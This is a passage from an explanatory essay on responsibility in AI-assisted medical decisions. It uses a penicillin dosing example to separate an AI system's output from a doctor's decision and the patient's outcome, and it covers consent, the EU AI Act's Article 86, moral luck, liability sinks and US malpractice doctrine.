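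The effect of one person's decision depends on what people later in the process would have done. If the doctor had followed the system instead of overriding it, the pharmacist might have noticed that the patient was an adult, phoned the doctor and had the dose changed to 500 mg. The patient would then have taken the same tablets either way, so Y(250) would equal Y(500) and the override would have had no effect on him, although it was still the right decision. If the pharmacist had checked nothing, the override might have made a difference.

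A pharmacist who sees only the prescription checks it independently of the AI system. If a hospital also showed pharmacists the system's recommendation, they would become users, and their check might become weaker. For example, if the system recommended 250 mg and the doctor merely copied that dose, the pharmacist might be reassured that the two matched.

Because patients choose whether to take a drug, the effect of prescribing it also differs from the effect of taking it. Suppose a drug would relieve 20 more patients in 100 if everyone took it, but a quarter of patients never start. If those patients would have benefited as much as the others, prescribing the drug relieves only 15 more in 100. A study that compares doctors with and without an AI system measures the effect on patients as they actually behave. A better recommendation may change the prescription and still do little for patients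 who can't afford the tablets, which gives the interviewed doctor one reason to want the price on the screen.

Some patients can't make these choices themselves. A parent usually decides for a young child, and the law may give someone else authority over treatment for an adult who can't decide. The caregiver then helps to make the decision and is also affected by it.

### What affected people can claim

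Patients and students can ask things of the people who decide about them. Four common claims concern different parts of the sequence.

| Claim | What it concerns | In the penicillin example |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | The output and its role | The patient learns that a system recommended 30 mg |
| To consent | The proposed treatment | The patient agrees to take 50 mg after hearing the risks and alternatives |
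| To contest | The data, the output or the decision | The patient says that his recorded weight is wrong, or asks for another dose |
| To be compensated | A harmful outcome and its cause | The patient shows that the wrong dose made him worse |

A patient who contests a decision about his dose needs to know whether to challenge the AI's output or the doctor's decision. Correcting his weight in the record might change the output, but it would not help if the doctor had already ignored the output. Compensation usually requires evidence that the dose caused the bad outcome, because the patient might have become just as ill on another dose.

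The claims also depend on one another. Austria's ministry responsible for consumer protection (Sozialministerium, 2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. Future patients have an interest in the prescription but cannot make these claims in practice, because nobody knows who they are. Only general rules, such as guidelines on when to prescribe antibiotics, can protect them.

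### Who needs which information

Mansi and colleagues' *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* divides the people with a stake in an AI-assisted decision into decision makers, decision subjects and legal representatives. This use of "stakeholder" is closer to Freeman's because it includes decision makers and lawyers.

Decision makers, such as doctors, need to know how accepting or rejecting a recommendation could affect their legal position and whether they can use the system's information to argue for a patient, for example when an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment. In the penicillin example, the doctor would want to know why the system recommended 30 mg and what record the hospital will keep of her override.

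Decision subjects, such as patients and loan applicants, need to know their rights and have enough information to challenge the result. They may not know that an algorithm was involved. Companies have more reason to build explanations that help doctors, who use the product, than explanations that help patients object. An explanation written for an insurer's staff might include the rule a claim failed but not how the patient can appeal.

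Legal representatives need evidence of what happened inside the system, which may include proprietary information about the model and its data. Mansi and colleagues cite research on public defenders who struggled to challenge forensic software even though they had evaluations of its performance, partly because they found it hard to understand how such technologies are developed. A lawyer for the penicillin patient might ask which version of the system was running, what data it received and how its creators had tested it.

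The three researchers also distinguish "legally informative" information, which describes laws and rights, from "legally actionable" information, which someone can use in a legal dispute. For example, a notice that patients may request their records is legally informative, while the doctor's note on why she chose 50 mg is legally actionable even though it doesn't describe any law.

That note supports her if it records that she checked the patient's weight and kidney function, but if it reads "usual dose", the patient's lawyer may use it to argue that she didn't think about the case. A hospital can't meet everyone's needs simply by recording more, because doctors who fear how their notes will be used may write less or follow the system to avoid explaining themselves. Mansi and colleagues proposed their three groups for designers to use, but did not test whether explanations built around them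 help anyone.

### Telling patients and asking for consent

Consent raises the question of how much a patient should hear about the system before treatment. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, point out that "consent for medical AI" can refer to three issues:

- whether the patient has validly agreed to the treatment itself
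- whether AI's part in the information or advice matters enough to that agreement for the patient to be told
- whether the hospital may lawfully process the patient's data.

A patient could agree to take penicillin without agreeing to let a software company keep his medical history. Legal analyses from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany suggest that existing consent law can deal with AI through concepts such as material risk and reasonable alternatives.

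Koliou and colleagues recommend disclosing the use of AI in proportion to what the system does. If AI only corrects the grammar of a leaflet that a clinician has approved, the hospital may not need to tell each patient. It should tell them about a chatbot that answers their questions, a personal risk estimate or a ranked list of treatments. In those cases, it should also explain the system's purpose and limits, how staff check its output and how patients can choose an alternative.

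The review sorts systems into five levels by function, from editing behind the scenes to influencing treatment. A system that recommends a dose of penicillin would probably be at the highest level. The doctor would then have a reason to mention the system even if she overrode its recommendation, because a recommendation she rejects can still change the dose she chooses. She can't be certain how much it affected her choice, so a rule based on the system's function is easier to follow than one based on its influence in each case.

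Telling patients everything also has a drawback, because consultations can be short. In a visit about a sore throat, five minutes spent on software could leave no time to warn the patient about allergic reactions. Koliou and colleagues warn against both treating every hidden software contribution as a separate consent issue and treating uncertain predictive systems like ordinary software.

Patients may accept AI-supported consent as valid without liking it. In a British experiment that the review cites, participants read about a consent conversation. When the conversation was with an AI system, 87.6 per cent judged the consent valid but only 59.5 per cent were satisfied. When the same conversation was attributed to a junior doctor or a surgeon, more than 93 per cent were satisfied. The case was imagined and the AI system itself obtained the consent, so the result doesn't show how patients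 would feel about a doctor who had consulted an AI system privately. The review covers only surgery, and nobody has yet tested its five levels in practice.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives some people affected by a decision a right to an explanation. The current text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person, or affect them about as significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

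Article 86 separates an AI system's output from the decision, much as the penicillin example does, although the Act elsewhere lists decisions among a system's outputs. A school that placed a student with a system's help would have to explain what part the system played and why the school chose that placement. The system's part may be hard to explain, because a teacher who has seen a recommendation doesn't know where she would have placed the student without it.

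Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a teacher's approval wouldn't remove the right. But "affected person" is narrower here than "stakeholder". The person must be subject to the decision, so the student would qualify but a sister who has to change schools to travel with him would not.

The right may also not cover the patient in the penicillin example. Annex III covers AI used in education, employment and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the teachers' placement system would probably fall under it. High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices comes under Annex I, which Article 86 does not mention. A European patient whose doctor used such a dosing system would have to seek an explanation under other laws.

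A loan applicant like OQ could ask her bank for an explanation, but the bank might be able to say only that her score was low. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so she might have to rely on the GDPR to learn more about the score itself.

The date on which the right starts to apply is open to argument. *Article 113* of the Act originally set a general starting date of 2 August 2026, and the Sozialministerium gave consumers that date for Article 86. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, it moved the starting date of the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August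 2026.

Because of two other provisions, the duty to give an explanation may have little practical effect yet. The rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III until December 2027. The amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the Chapter III rules apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A state school that already uses a placement system might therefore argue that it owes students no explanation until then.

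Students may also not know to ask for an explanation. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people about the use of certain high-risk systems, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this as a right with a grace period. The duty is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so it starts for Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. If Article 86 already applies, people have a right to an explanation of a system that the Act does not yet require anyone to tell them about.

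### A patient who asks a chatbot

A woman with a sore throat has some leftover penicillin V tablets and asks a chatbot how much to take. It recommends 250 mg twice a day. Her throat hurts badly, so she takes 500 mg twice a day, and three days later the pain has gone. The output, decision and outcome are as easy to tell apart as they were with the doctor. She is the user because she works with the system and chooses the dose, and she is also a stakeholder because she takes the drug.

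"User" and "stakeholder" are therefore roles, and one person can have both. Nobody else checks the output before she decides. Nobody has confirmed that she has strep, and no pharmacist will query the dose. She has the authority to decide about her own body and plenty of time to do so, but she may lack the information she needs to make an informed choice.

A patient who asks a chatbot herself influences the output more than a patient whose doctor uses the system. Koliou and colleagues note that a language model may answer differently when someone repeats or rephrases a question. If the patient forgets to mention a penicillin allergy, the chatbot may give an answer that is reasonable for the question she typed but dangerous for her.

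Her claims also change. She knows that she is using AI, and she can reject its answer by ignoring it. Nobody asks for her consent, so nobody has to check that she understands the risks. Article 86 would not help her, because no deployer has made a decision about her. Whether she could claim compensation for bad advice depends on liability law.

Her choice still affects other people, including her household and future patients. If she asks about her son's sore throat instead, she is the user and he is the patient who takes the tablets. No doctor is there to notice if she types the wrong age.

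The patient might also ask a doctor for 250 mg, the figure in the chatbot's answer, without saying where it came from. The doctor has never used the chatbot, but its output may influence the prescription. In this case, the patient is the user and the doctor is a stakeholder.

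## Why running the three together misplaces responsibility

A patient harmed by a prescription may want compensation, and the hospital will want to prevent a repeat. Both need to know who did what. Suppose a hospital committee reviews the cases of three adults with strep whose doctors all used the same AI system to choose a dose of penicillin V.

For one patient, the system recommended a children's regimen, 250 mg twice a day. His doctor had ten free minutes but signed the order without opening the record, and the patient developed quinsy, an abscess beside the tonsil. The incident report reads, "The AI prescribed it." This wording confuses the system's recommendation with the doctor's decision to sign the order.

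Another patient's doctor saw the same recommendation, checked his record, found no allergy and prescribed 500 mg twice a day, as the CDC advises. The patient had a severe allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted. A committee member concluded, "He came to harm, so she prescribed badly." The member confused the doctor's decision with its outcome, a mistake that outcome bias makes more likely.

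For the last patient, the system correctly recommended 500 mg twice a day for ten days. His doctor was in a hurry and ordered only two days of tablets, and the infection came back worse. The patient's brother complains that "the AI harmed him". He confuses the output with the outcome and leaves out the doctor's decision to shorten the course.

| Statement | Wrongly blamed | Wrongly excused | Wrongly credited in a similar case that ends well |
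|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI prescribed it" | AI creators, for an order they did not sign | The doctor who signed without reading | The AI system, when a doctor corrected its dose |
| "He came to harm, so she prescribed badly" | The doctor who prescribed soundly | Anyone else at fault, such as a clerk who left a known allergy out of the record | A doctor who signed without reading |
| "The AI harmed him" | AI creators, for advice that was right | The doctor who shortened the course | The supplier, for a recovery that would have happened anyway |

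The AI's creators deserve blame for its recommendation of a child's dose for an adult. The incident report is wrong to also blame them for the doctor's decision to sign the order. This mistake may also lead to an incomplete fix, because the hospital could have the model corrected and never look at how its doctors sign orders. "The AI prescribed it" would be accurate only if the system sent orders to the pharmacy without review.

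### The argument in three premises

The general argument against these confusions runs as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for something only to the extent that they could control it and could have known what might follow.
2. Different people control the output, the decision and the outcome, and to different degrees.
3. Treating two of these as one thing assigns to one person what another person controlled.

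Therefore, running them together misplaces moral responsibility.

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, rely on a principle close to premise 1. They hold a person responsible for an action's consequences only if she was free to act otherwise and a reasonable person could have foreseen them. The doctor who signed for 250 mg meets both conditions, because she could have opened the record and anyone with her training knows that adults need more than children. The doctor whose patient had the allergic reaction was free to prescribe something else but could not have foreseen the harm.

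Premise 2 describes how the work is divided among the AI's creators, the hospital, the doctor and the patient, none of whom fully controls how the infection responds. It mentions degrees because control overlaps. For example, a doctor who rejects a recommendation can still prescribe a different dose because of it.

The argument concerns only moral responsibility, and its conclusion describes a tendency. Committee members who all know that the doctor signed the order can write "the AI prescribed it" as shorthand without misleading one another. The wording matters more when the reader is an insurer, a court or another hospital that knows the case only from the report.

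### Luck and liability without fault

Suppose two doctors each sign for 250 mg without reading the order. One patient recovers, and the other develops quinsy and nearly dies. The doctors did the same thing with the same information, yet many people would put more blame on the one whose patient nearly died.

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each discussed cases like this in a 1976 paper called *Moral Luck*. Nagel described a conflict between the principle that we should judge people only for what they control and our habit of judging them partly by results that depend on luck. He did not think we could easily give up either. If the habit is justified, responsibility depends on more than control and knowledge, and premise 1 is too strong.

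A weaker premise would still support most of the argument. Suppose a person deserves blame only if she had some control and some chance of foreseeing harm, but luck can then increase the blame. The doctor whose patient nearly died might deserve more blame than her colleague, because she was already at fault. The doctor whose patient had an unforeseeable reaction would still deserve none, and neither would the creators of the AI whose correct advice a hurried doctor cut short. Moral luck makes it harder to say how much blame someone deserves, but it gives no reason to shift the blame to someone else.

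Williams also noticed that people can regret harm they caused without being at fault. A lorry driver who blamelessly kills a child will feel worse than a bystander, and we might think less of him if he didn't. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) notes that clinicians often feel responsible for safety incidents even when the organisation is at fault, and that some suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. A doctor's guilt is therefore poor evidence that she decided badly.

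Strict liability is a different challenge, because it makes people pay for harm without proof that they were at fault. A US manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it took all possible care. Under a rule called vicarious liability, a hospital can owe damages for the negligence of a doctor it employs, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Lawmakers may adopt such rules for reasons that don't depend on blame, such as compensating patients, spreading the cost of injuries or encouraging companies to make safer products.

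Under these rules, legal liability can differ from moral responsibility, but that doesn't refute a premise about moral responsibility. The rules also rely on the distinction between output, decision and outcome. A patient who sues over a defective AI system has to show both that the system was defective and that the defect harmed him. Vicarious liability, as Lawton and colleagues point out, requires a finding that the employee was at fault, so a hospital that was not itself at fault pays only after a court has found fault with the doctor's decision.

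### Outputs that nobody could foresee

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a learning machine's behaviour may be outside anyone's control. Neither its makers nor its users can predict what it will do once it has learned from new data. If blame requires control, there may be nobody to blame for the harm it causes.

Suppose the hospital's dosing system keeps learning from the orders its doctors sign. After a winter with many sick children, it starts recommending 250 mg twice a day to small adults. No programmer wrote that rule, and the doctors can't see it. On Matthias's view, the AI creators did not control this output, so premise 2 would fail.

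But one can distinguish control over a particular recommendation from control over the system. The AI creators chose to let the system keep learning after they sold it, and they could have set a minimum dose for adults. Smith and colleagues argue that software companies build clinical systems voluntarily and should think carefully about the foreseeable consequences of deploying them. A company can foresee that some recommendations will be wrong without knowing which. The hospital could also have compared recommended doses with its guidelines each month. *Beyond Automation*, a framework for medical responsibility, similarly holds that distributing responsibility does not have to eliminate it.

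This reply does not cover every case. Some errors will escape any test that a careful company or hospital could reasonably run, and then nobody deserves blame. A compensation system based on fault gives the injured patient nothing in such a case. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists what he would have to establish: whom to sue, whether the error came from the data or the system, and, if it came from the system, whether someone could have foreseen it.

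A no-fault fund would pay him without settling those questions. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) describe how one could work for medical AI, funded by fees on the parties involved, such as a charge for each patient affected by an algorithm. Florida already has a similar fund for certain birth injuries, financed by fees on doctors and a charge on each birth, but technical disputes about jurisdiction have still led to duplicate lawsuits. Maliha and colleagues think special arrangements suit opaque systems that keep changing, while ordinary liability suits a fixed formula that a doctor can check. However, a fund that paid without anyone establishing who erred would give companies little reason to correct their systems, unless it charged higher fees for systems that caused more injuries.

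### Responsibility held jointly

Some writers prefer to hold everyone involved responsible together. Smith and colleagues conclude that clinicians and software companies should share moral responsibility for the results of using AI. Benny Chan, a lawyer at Canada's Department of Justice, proposes treating physicians, manufacturers and hospitals as a common enterprise when a clinical AI system causes harm. Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, if hospitals have access to the information they need.

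If the doctor and the AI's creators are jointly responsible for the whole event, treating the output and the decision as one is largely harmless for the patient. He wants compensation, and nobody should use the distinction to make him first prove whether the model or the doctor made the mistake.

The distinction matters again once the patient has been paid. Suppose a court awards him £100,000 and the hospital pays all of it. To argue that the supplier should refund £60,000, the hospital must separate the supplier's faulty recommendation from its own doctor's careless signature. In England and Wales, a liable clinician can seek a contribution under a 1978 law, according to Lawton and colleagues, but she would have to show that the supplier was also liable, and the supplier may have excluded such claims in its contract.

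The moral case for sharing responsibility also depends on what each party did. Smith and colleagues argue that a software company owes patients a duty of care because it intends its output to influence their treatment. This is a reason to hold the company responsible for the output, but it would be a strange reason to blame it when a doctor rejects good advice in order to finish work early.

### A formula for degrees of responsibility

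Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure how responsible one event is for another. They ask how many other things would have to change before the result depended on that event alone. If the smallest such number is k, then

Degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

An event that isn't a cause scores 0. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the formula with an election among 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each vote for him scores 1, because changing it would have reversed the result. If he wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6.

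Now suppose a doctor consults two dosing systems and prescribes a harmful dose if either recommends it. Let A1 and A2 be 1 when the first and second systems recommend that dose, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the doctor prescribes it, and Y is 1 if the patient comes to harm:

D = 1 if A1 = 1 or A2 = 1

Y = D

Both systems recommend the harmful dose, the doctor prescribes it and the patient comes to harm.

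| Event | What else must change first | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first system's recommendation | The second system must not recommend the dose | 1 | 1/2 |
| The second system's recommendation | The first system must not recommend the dose | 1 | 1/2 |
| The doctor's prescription | Nothing | 0 | 1 |

The formula solves a problem about causes. If either system had made no recommendation, the doctor would have followed the other's and the patient would still have been harmed. By a simple test of what would have happened otherwise, then, neither recommendation caused the harm. Lawyers have their own way of avoiding this result, the NESS test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with the structural definition of a cause. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each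 recommendation counts as a cause, because either one was enough to make this doctor prescribe the dose.

The scores do not measure blame. They add up to 2, so a court couldn't use them as shares of the damages. They also change for reasons that have nothing to do with how anyone behaved:

- If the hospital removes the second system, the first system's score rises from 1/2 to 1, although its advice is exactly as bad as before.
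- If the hospital uses ten systems that all make the same mistake, each scores 1/10.
- If the doctor prescribes the dose only when both systems recommend it, both systems and the doctor score 1.

A supplier isn't less to blame just because a competitor made the same error. The doctor's score doesn't measure her conduct either, since she scores 1 whether she studied the record for an hour or never opened it.

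Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame" that takes account of what a person believed. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations she considered possible before she acted, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. Suppose the doctor thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the dose would harm this patient. Her degree of blame is then

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02

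If she could have learned from the patient's record that the chance was 90 per cent, the same calculation gives 0.9. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer might argue for using 0.9 because the doctor should have known. Which figure to use depends on whether she had the time and a reason to check, so the formula alone can't determine it.

Even this second measure does not capture moral blame, because it leaves out intentions and alternatives by design. A doctor who accepts a 2 per cent risk because every other treatment is more dangerous gets the same score as one who accepts it to save five minutes.

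### Crumple zones and liability sinks

Anyone who mistook the degrees of responsibility for blame would blame the doctor twice as much as either system, only because both recommendations had to pass through her. Critics of medical AI fear that separating the output from the decision also shifts blame to doctors in practice, because everyone else can blame the doctor once a hospital calls her the decision-maker.

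The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if she had little control over what went wrong.

Smith and colleagues apply the idea to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that gave doctors a ranked list of cancer treatments. An IBM consultant explained that Watson made recommendations and did not decide what a doctor should do. The penicillin example draws the same distinction between output and decision, but here the distinction served the company's interests. SCHUFA used it in the same way when the company said that only its customers made decisions.

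Lawton and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a person who absorbs liability as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. Their example is a system that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its recommendation may make her doubt her own judgment. Guidance from the National Health Service in England still requires a health professional to make the final decision, and warns that she may be legally accountable for it. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer this arrangement, because a product that supports clinicians reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one that makes diagnoses.

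Lawton and colleagues see the same pattern in cars. They report that in many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before impact. The driver was then formally in charge but had no time to do anything. A doctor with forty orders waiting and a few seconds for each is in a similar position.

#### Why patients sue the clinician

The law of England and Wales gives patients practical reasons to sue the clinician and her employer, even when a faulty output contributed to the harm. A patient who claims against the manufacturer has to identify and prove a defect in a complicated product, which requires expensive experts. Software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which predates modern software. Courts also assess a defect as of the date of supply, disregarding later updates. The manufacturer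 can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and her employer can afford to pay. But the claim succeeds only if the court finds her at fault. Smith and colleagues add that a lawsuit can damage a clinician's career and private life even if she pays nothing. They also argue that a company which expects clinicians to take the blame has less reason to make its product safe.

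#### What doctors fear

Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, asked 19 US physicians how they would use an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. Nine of them appear to be the doctors from the study behind the penicillin example. The title comes from a physician who said they would remain fully responsible as the prescriber, so they would feel more comfortable after consulting a specialist and documenting the consultation.

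The physicians' record systems already show safety warnings that the FDA requires for certain dangerous drugs. A doctor has to confirm that she has read them, and her click becomes part of the medical record. The physicians didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would count legally in the same way. One wanted to give the tool feedback about patients with several illnesses, but worried about how a ticked box would look in a lawsuit.

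Another physician asked whether noticing an error in the tool would create a duty to report it, and did not want to be liable for failing to catch such errors. This physician would avoid the feedback button and email the medical director instead. If many doctors did the same, the tool's creators would learn about errors later, and the next patient might be harmed. These interviews are evidence of what doctors believe about the law, and a court might treat the clicks differently.

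#### How far the charge succeeds

The critics are right that companies use the distinction to protect themselves. But the fact that the doctor made the decision does not imply that she alone is responsible for the harm. A company that concludes this is itself running output, decision and outcome together, because it treats the decision as the whole cause of the outcome and ignores that the output was faulty before the doctor saw it.

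Premise 1 also limits the doctor's responsibility. Smith and colleagues ask how a clinician could confidently spot an error in a system that her hospital uses because it can process information better than she can. When they disagree, either she or the system may be wrong, and if she can't examine its reasoning, she has little basis for choosing. She may have formal authority over the prescription but lack the information that would make her fully responsible for it.

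A record that separates output, decision and outcome can still lead readers to misplace responsibility. If it contains only "The AI recommended 250 mg, the doctor prescribed 250 mg, and the patient developed quinsy", a reader may blame the doctor for everything. A fair record would also include how much time she had, what she could see on the screen and whether the hospital penalised overrides.

#### Alternatives to the sole decider

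Lawton and colleagues would also change the systems. In one of their designs, the AI might predict how likely the patient is to recover by day three on each dose, but it would make no recommendation. The doctor and patient would then discuss the figures. In a more advanced design, the AI talks with both of them before they decide. Lawton and colleagues acknowledge that neither design would necessarily remove the doctor's liability, but argue that doctors would accept liability more readily for decisions they understood and controlled.

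Smith and colleagues give a reason to doubt the version with predictions. If an opaque system gives a doctor a probability that is supposedly more reliable than her own estimate, that probability may influence her as a recommendation would. Predictions would help only if she could judge them, for example by the system's past accuracy for similar patients.

Lawton and colleagues also discuss an insurance scheme in which clinicians and software companies pool the risk, and reforms that would bring software clearly within product liability law. These proposals would change who pays without requiring the doctor to understand the model. The article is a short opinion piece that tests none of them. Its lead author, a head of clinical AI at a hospital trust, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

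### Price, Gerke and Cohen's table

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out how US malpractice law would probably treat a doctor who follows or rejects AI advice. Under that law, a doctor is liable if she failed to meet the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, and that failure injured the patient.

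This example restates their scheme for an adult with strep. Suppose 500 mg twice a day is the standard of care and 250 mg twice a day is nonstandard, but a few adults do better on the lower dose because the full dose makes them seriously ill. In the table, advice is "right" if it suits the particular patient.

| AI recommends | Is the advice right? | Doctor prescribes | Result | Is the doctor liable? |
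|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mg | Yes | 500 mg | Recovers | No |
| 500 mg | Yes | 250 mg | Injured | Probably |
| 500 mg | No | 500 mg | Injured | Probably not |
| 500 mg | No | 250 mg | Recovers | No |
| 250 mg | Yes | 250 mg | Recovers | No |
| 250 mg | Yes | 500 mg | Injured | Probably not |
| 250 mg | No | 250 mg | Injured | Probably |
| 250 mg | No | 500 mg | Recovers | No |

The doctor is probably liable in only two rows. In both, she prescribed 250 mg and the patient was worse off for it. The AI recommended 500 mg in one of these rows and 250 mg in the other. If S(x) is again the set of doses that the standard allows for this patient, she is liable when her decision, D, lies outside S(x) and causes a bad outcome, Y, regardless of the AI's output, A.

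The rule therefore separates the output from the decision, but it also means a doctor is always legally safer prescribing 500 mg, even when the system correctly recommends 250 mg for an unusual patient. This gives her a reason to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, so patients lose any benefit from its unusual but correct advice.

Liability also depends on luck. A doctor who prescribes 250 mg, contrary to the standard, owes nothing if the patient happens to recover, because malpractice law compensates injuries. But she may have decided just as badly as a colleague whose patient developed quinsy.

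Responsibility is harder to assign in real cases than in the table. Maliha and colleagues report that most US courts don't treat clinical guidelines as definitive proof of the standard of care, so the CDC's regimens would be evidence but might not settle whether a doctor met that standard. They also infer from older cases that doctors would bear the burden of AI errors. Courts have let claims proceed against practitioners who relied on an intake form that did not ask for a full history. Many have been unwilling to excuse malpractice even when a technician or manufacturer made a mistake, and they have generally been reluctant to reduce a doctor's liability even when a drug company gave inadequate warnings.

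### The learned intermediary doctrine

Under the learned intermediary doctrine in US law, a drug manufacturer meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. The doctor knows the patient and is supposed to pass on what matters. If she doesn't, the patient's claim is against her, under malpractice or informed consent law.

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) explains that the doctrine's effect depends on who receives the AI's advice. If a dosing system advises a doctor, she stands between the supplier and the patient, and the doctrine may protect the supplier from claims that it failed to warn the patient. If a chatbot advises a patient directly, the supplier loses this protection because there is no intermediary. The woman who asked a chatbot about her leftover penicillin would face one less obstacle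 to suing its maker, though it is unsettled which legal theory she could use.

In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed one such theory to proceed, holding in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot can count as a product for claims about defective design. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed the ruling. The case did not concern medical prescribing, so it offers only indirect support to a patient whose chatbot gave them the wrong dose.

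The doctrine assumes that the doctor can evaluate the product. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* disputes this for text-generating AI. A doctor can usually interpret a drug warning for a particular patient, but she is less able than the developer to notice when a language model has invented the evidence in a fluent explanation, especially during a busy clinic. If courts applied the doctrine to such systems without asking what the doctor could check, they would turn her into the crumple zone that Elish described. They would also give suppliers a legal reason to keep a doctor between their system and the patient, even if she could not catch its errors.

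### Hospitals and AI creators

A hospital can be liable for its own mistakes as well as its doctors'. Maliha and colleagues give the example of a blood pressure algorithm trained mostly on young, healthy people. A health system that used it for older patients without checking could be liable for the resulting injuries. Its mistake would be choosing the algorithm, long before any doctor saw a recommendation.

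Claims against AI creators are harder. US courts have hesitated to apply product liability to software, and their rulings are inconsistent. Federal approval can also protect a company. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked state-law claims about the safety of a device that had passed the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims about a device the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing one. Most AI devices are cleared by this easier route, so their makers usually can't rely on federal approval to block a claim.

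The parties can also divide the cost by contract. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for the system and accepts liability for injuries it causes. A supplier of dosing software could make a similar promise to a hospital. Whether it would do so depends partly on bargaining power, and a small clinic may have to accept the supplier's terms.

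European law is moving toward clearer claims against software companies. According to *Beyond Automation*, the EU's revised product liability rules cover software, including AI, but their practical effect will depend on how member states implement them. The framework requires product defects, organisational failures and professional fault to be assessed separately, because each may have a different legal basis. In the penicillin case, these would be the faulty recommendation, the hospital's failure to test the system and the doctor's careless signature, and a court could find all three or any one without the others.

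### Whether doctors must defer to AI

As of 2026, US doctors have no general duty to follow an AI recommendation. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still consider the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI assists with it. A doctor who prescribed 30 mg of penicillin to an adult with strep could not defend herself merely by saying that the system had recommended it.

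This could change if using AI became part of the standard of care. The most affected rows of the table would be the two in which the system recommends 250 mg and the patient comes to harm. A doctor who followed the recommendation might be able to cite it in her defence, while one who rejected it and prescribed 500 mg might become liable if the system had been right. Price and colleagues expected the defence to become available well before the new liability arose, according to the trade news site HealthExec. One reason is that US law often protects a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession, so doctors who kept to older methods would probably be protected from liability for some time.

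A duty to consult AI would differ from a duty to obey it. Etkin and Joralemon cite scholars who think that failing to consult an available tool could one day be malpractice. Even then, a competent doctor would have to consider whether the advice suited her patient. Someone who had to accept every recommendation would not be making a decision, so it would be hard to justify holding her responsible for one.

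Etkin and Joralemon see a more immediate duty in the opposite direction. As more patients take advice from chatbots, a court might expect a reasonable doctor to ask about it. This is their prediction of how malpractice law could develop, and they cite no ruling that imposes such a duty. US hospitals already have to ask what drugs and supplements a patient takes, but the usual questions may miss a drug he is only considering or one he has stopped on a chatbot's advice. Etkin and Joralemon recommend that intake forms include a short question about chatbots and that doctors record why they accepted or rejected any AI advice. A patient who requests 250 mg of penicillin might then say where he got that dose.

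## How lay people judge doctors who follow or reject AI advice

In the liability table based on Price, Gerke and Cohen's work, a doctor's liability depends on whether she kept to the standard of care, whatever the AI recommended. But in US malpractice trials, a lay jury usually decides whether the doctor acted reasonably, and jurors may take the recommendation into account. Most claims settle before trial, but the likely verdict still affects the settlement. To find out how jurors might think, researchers have asked members of the public to judge doctors in imagined cases.

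### A chemotherapy dose

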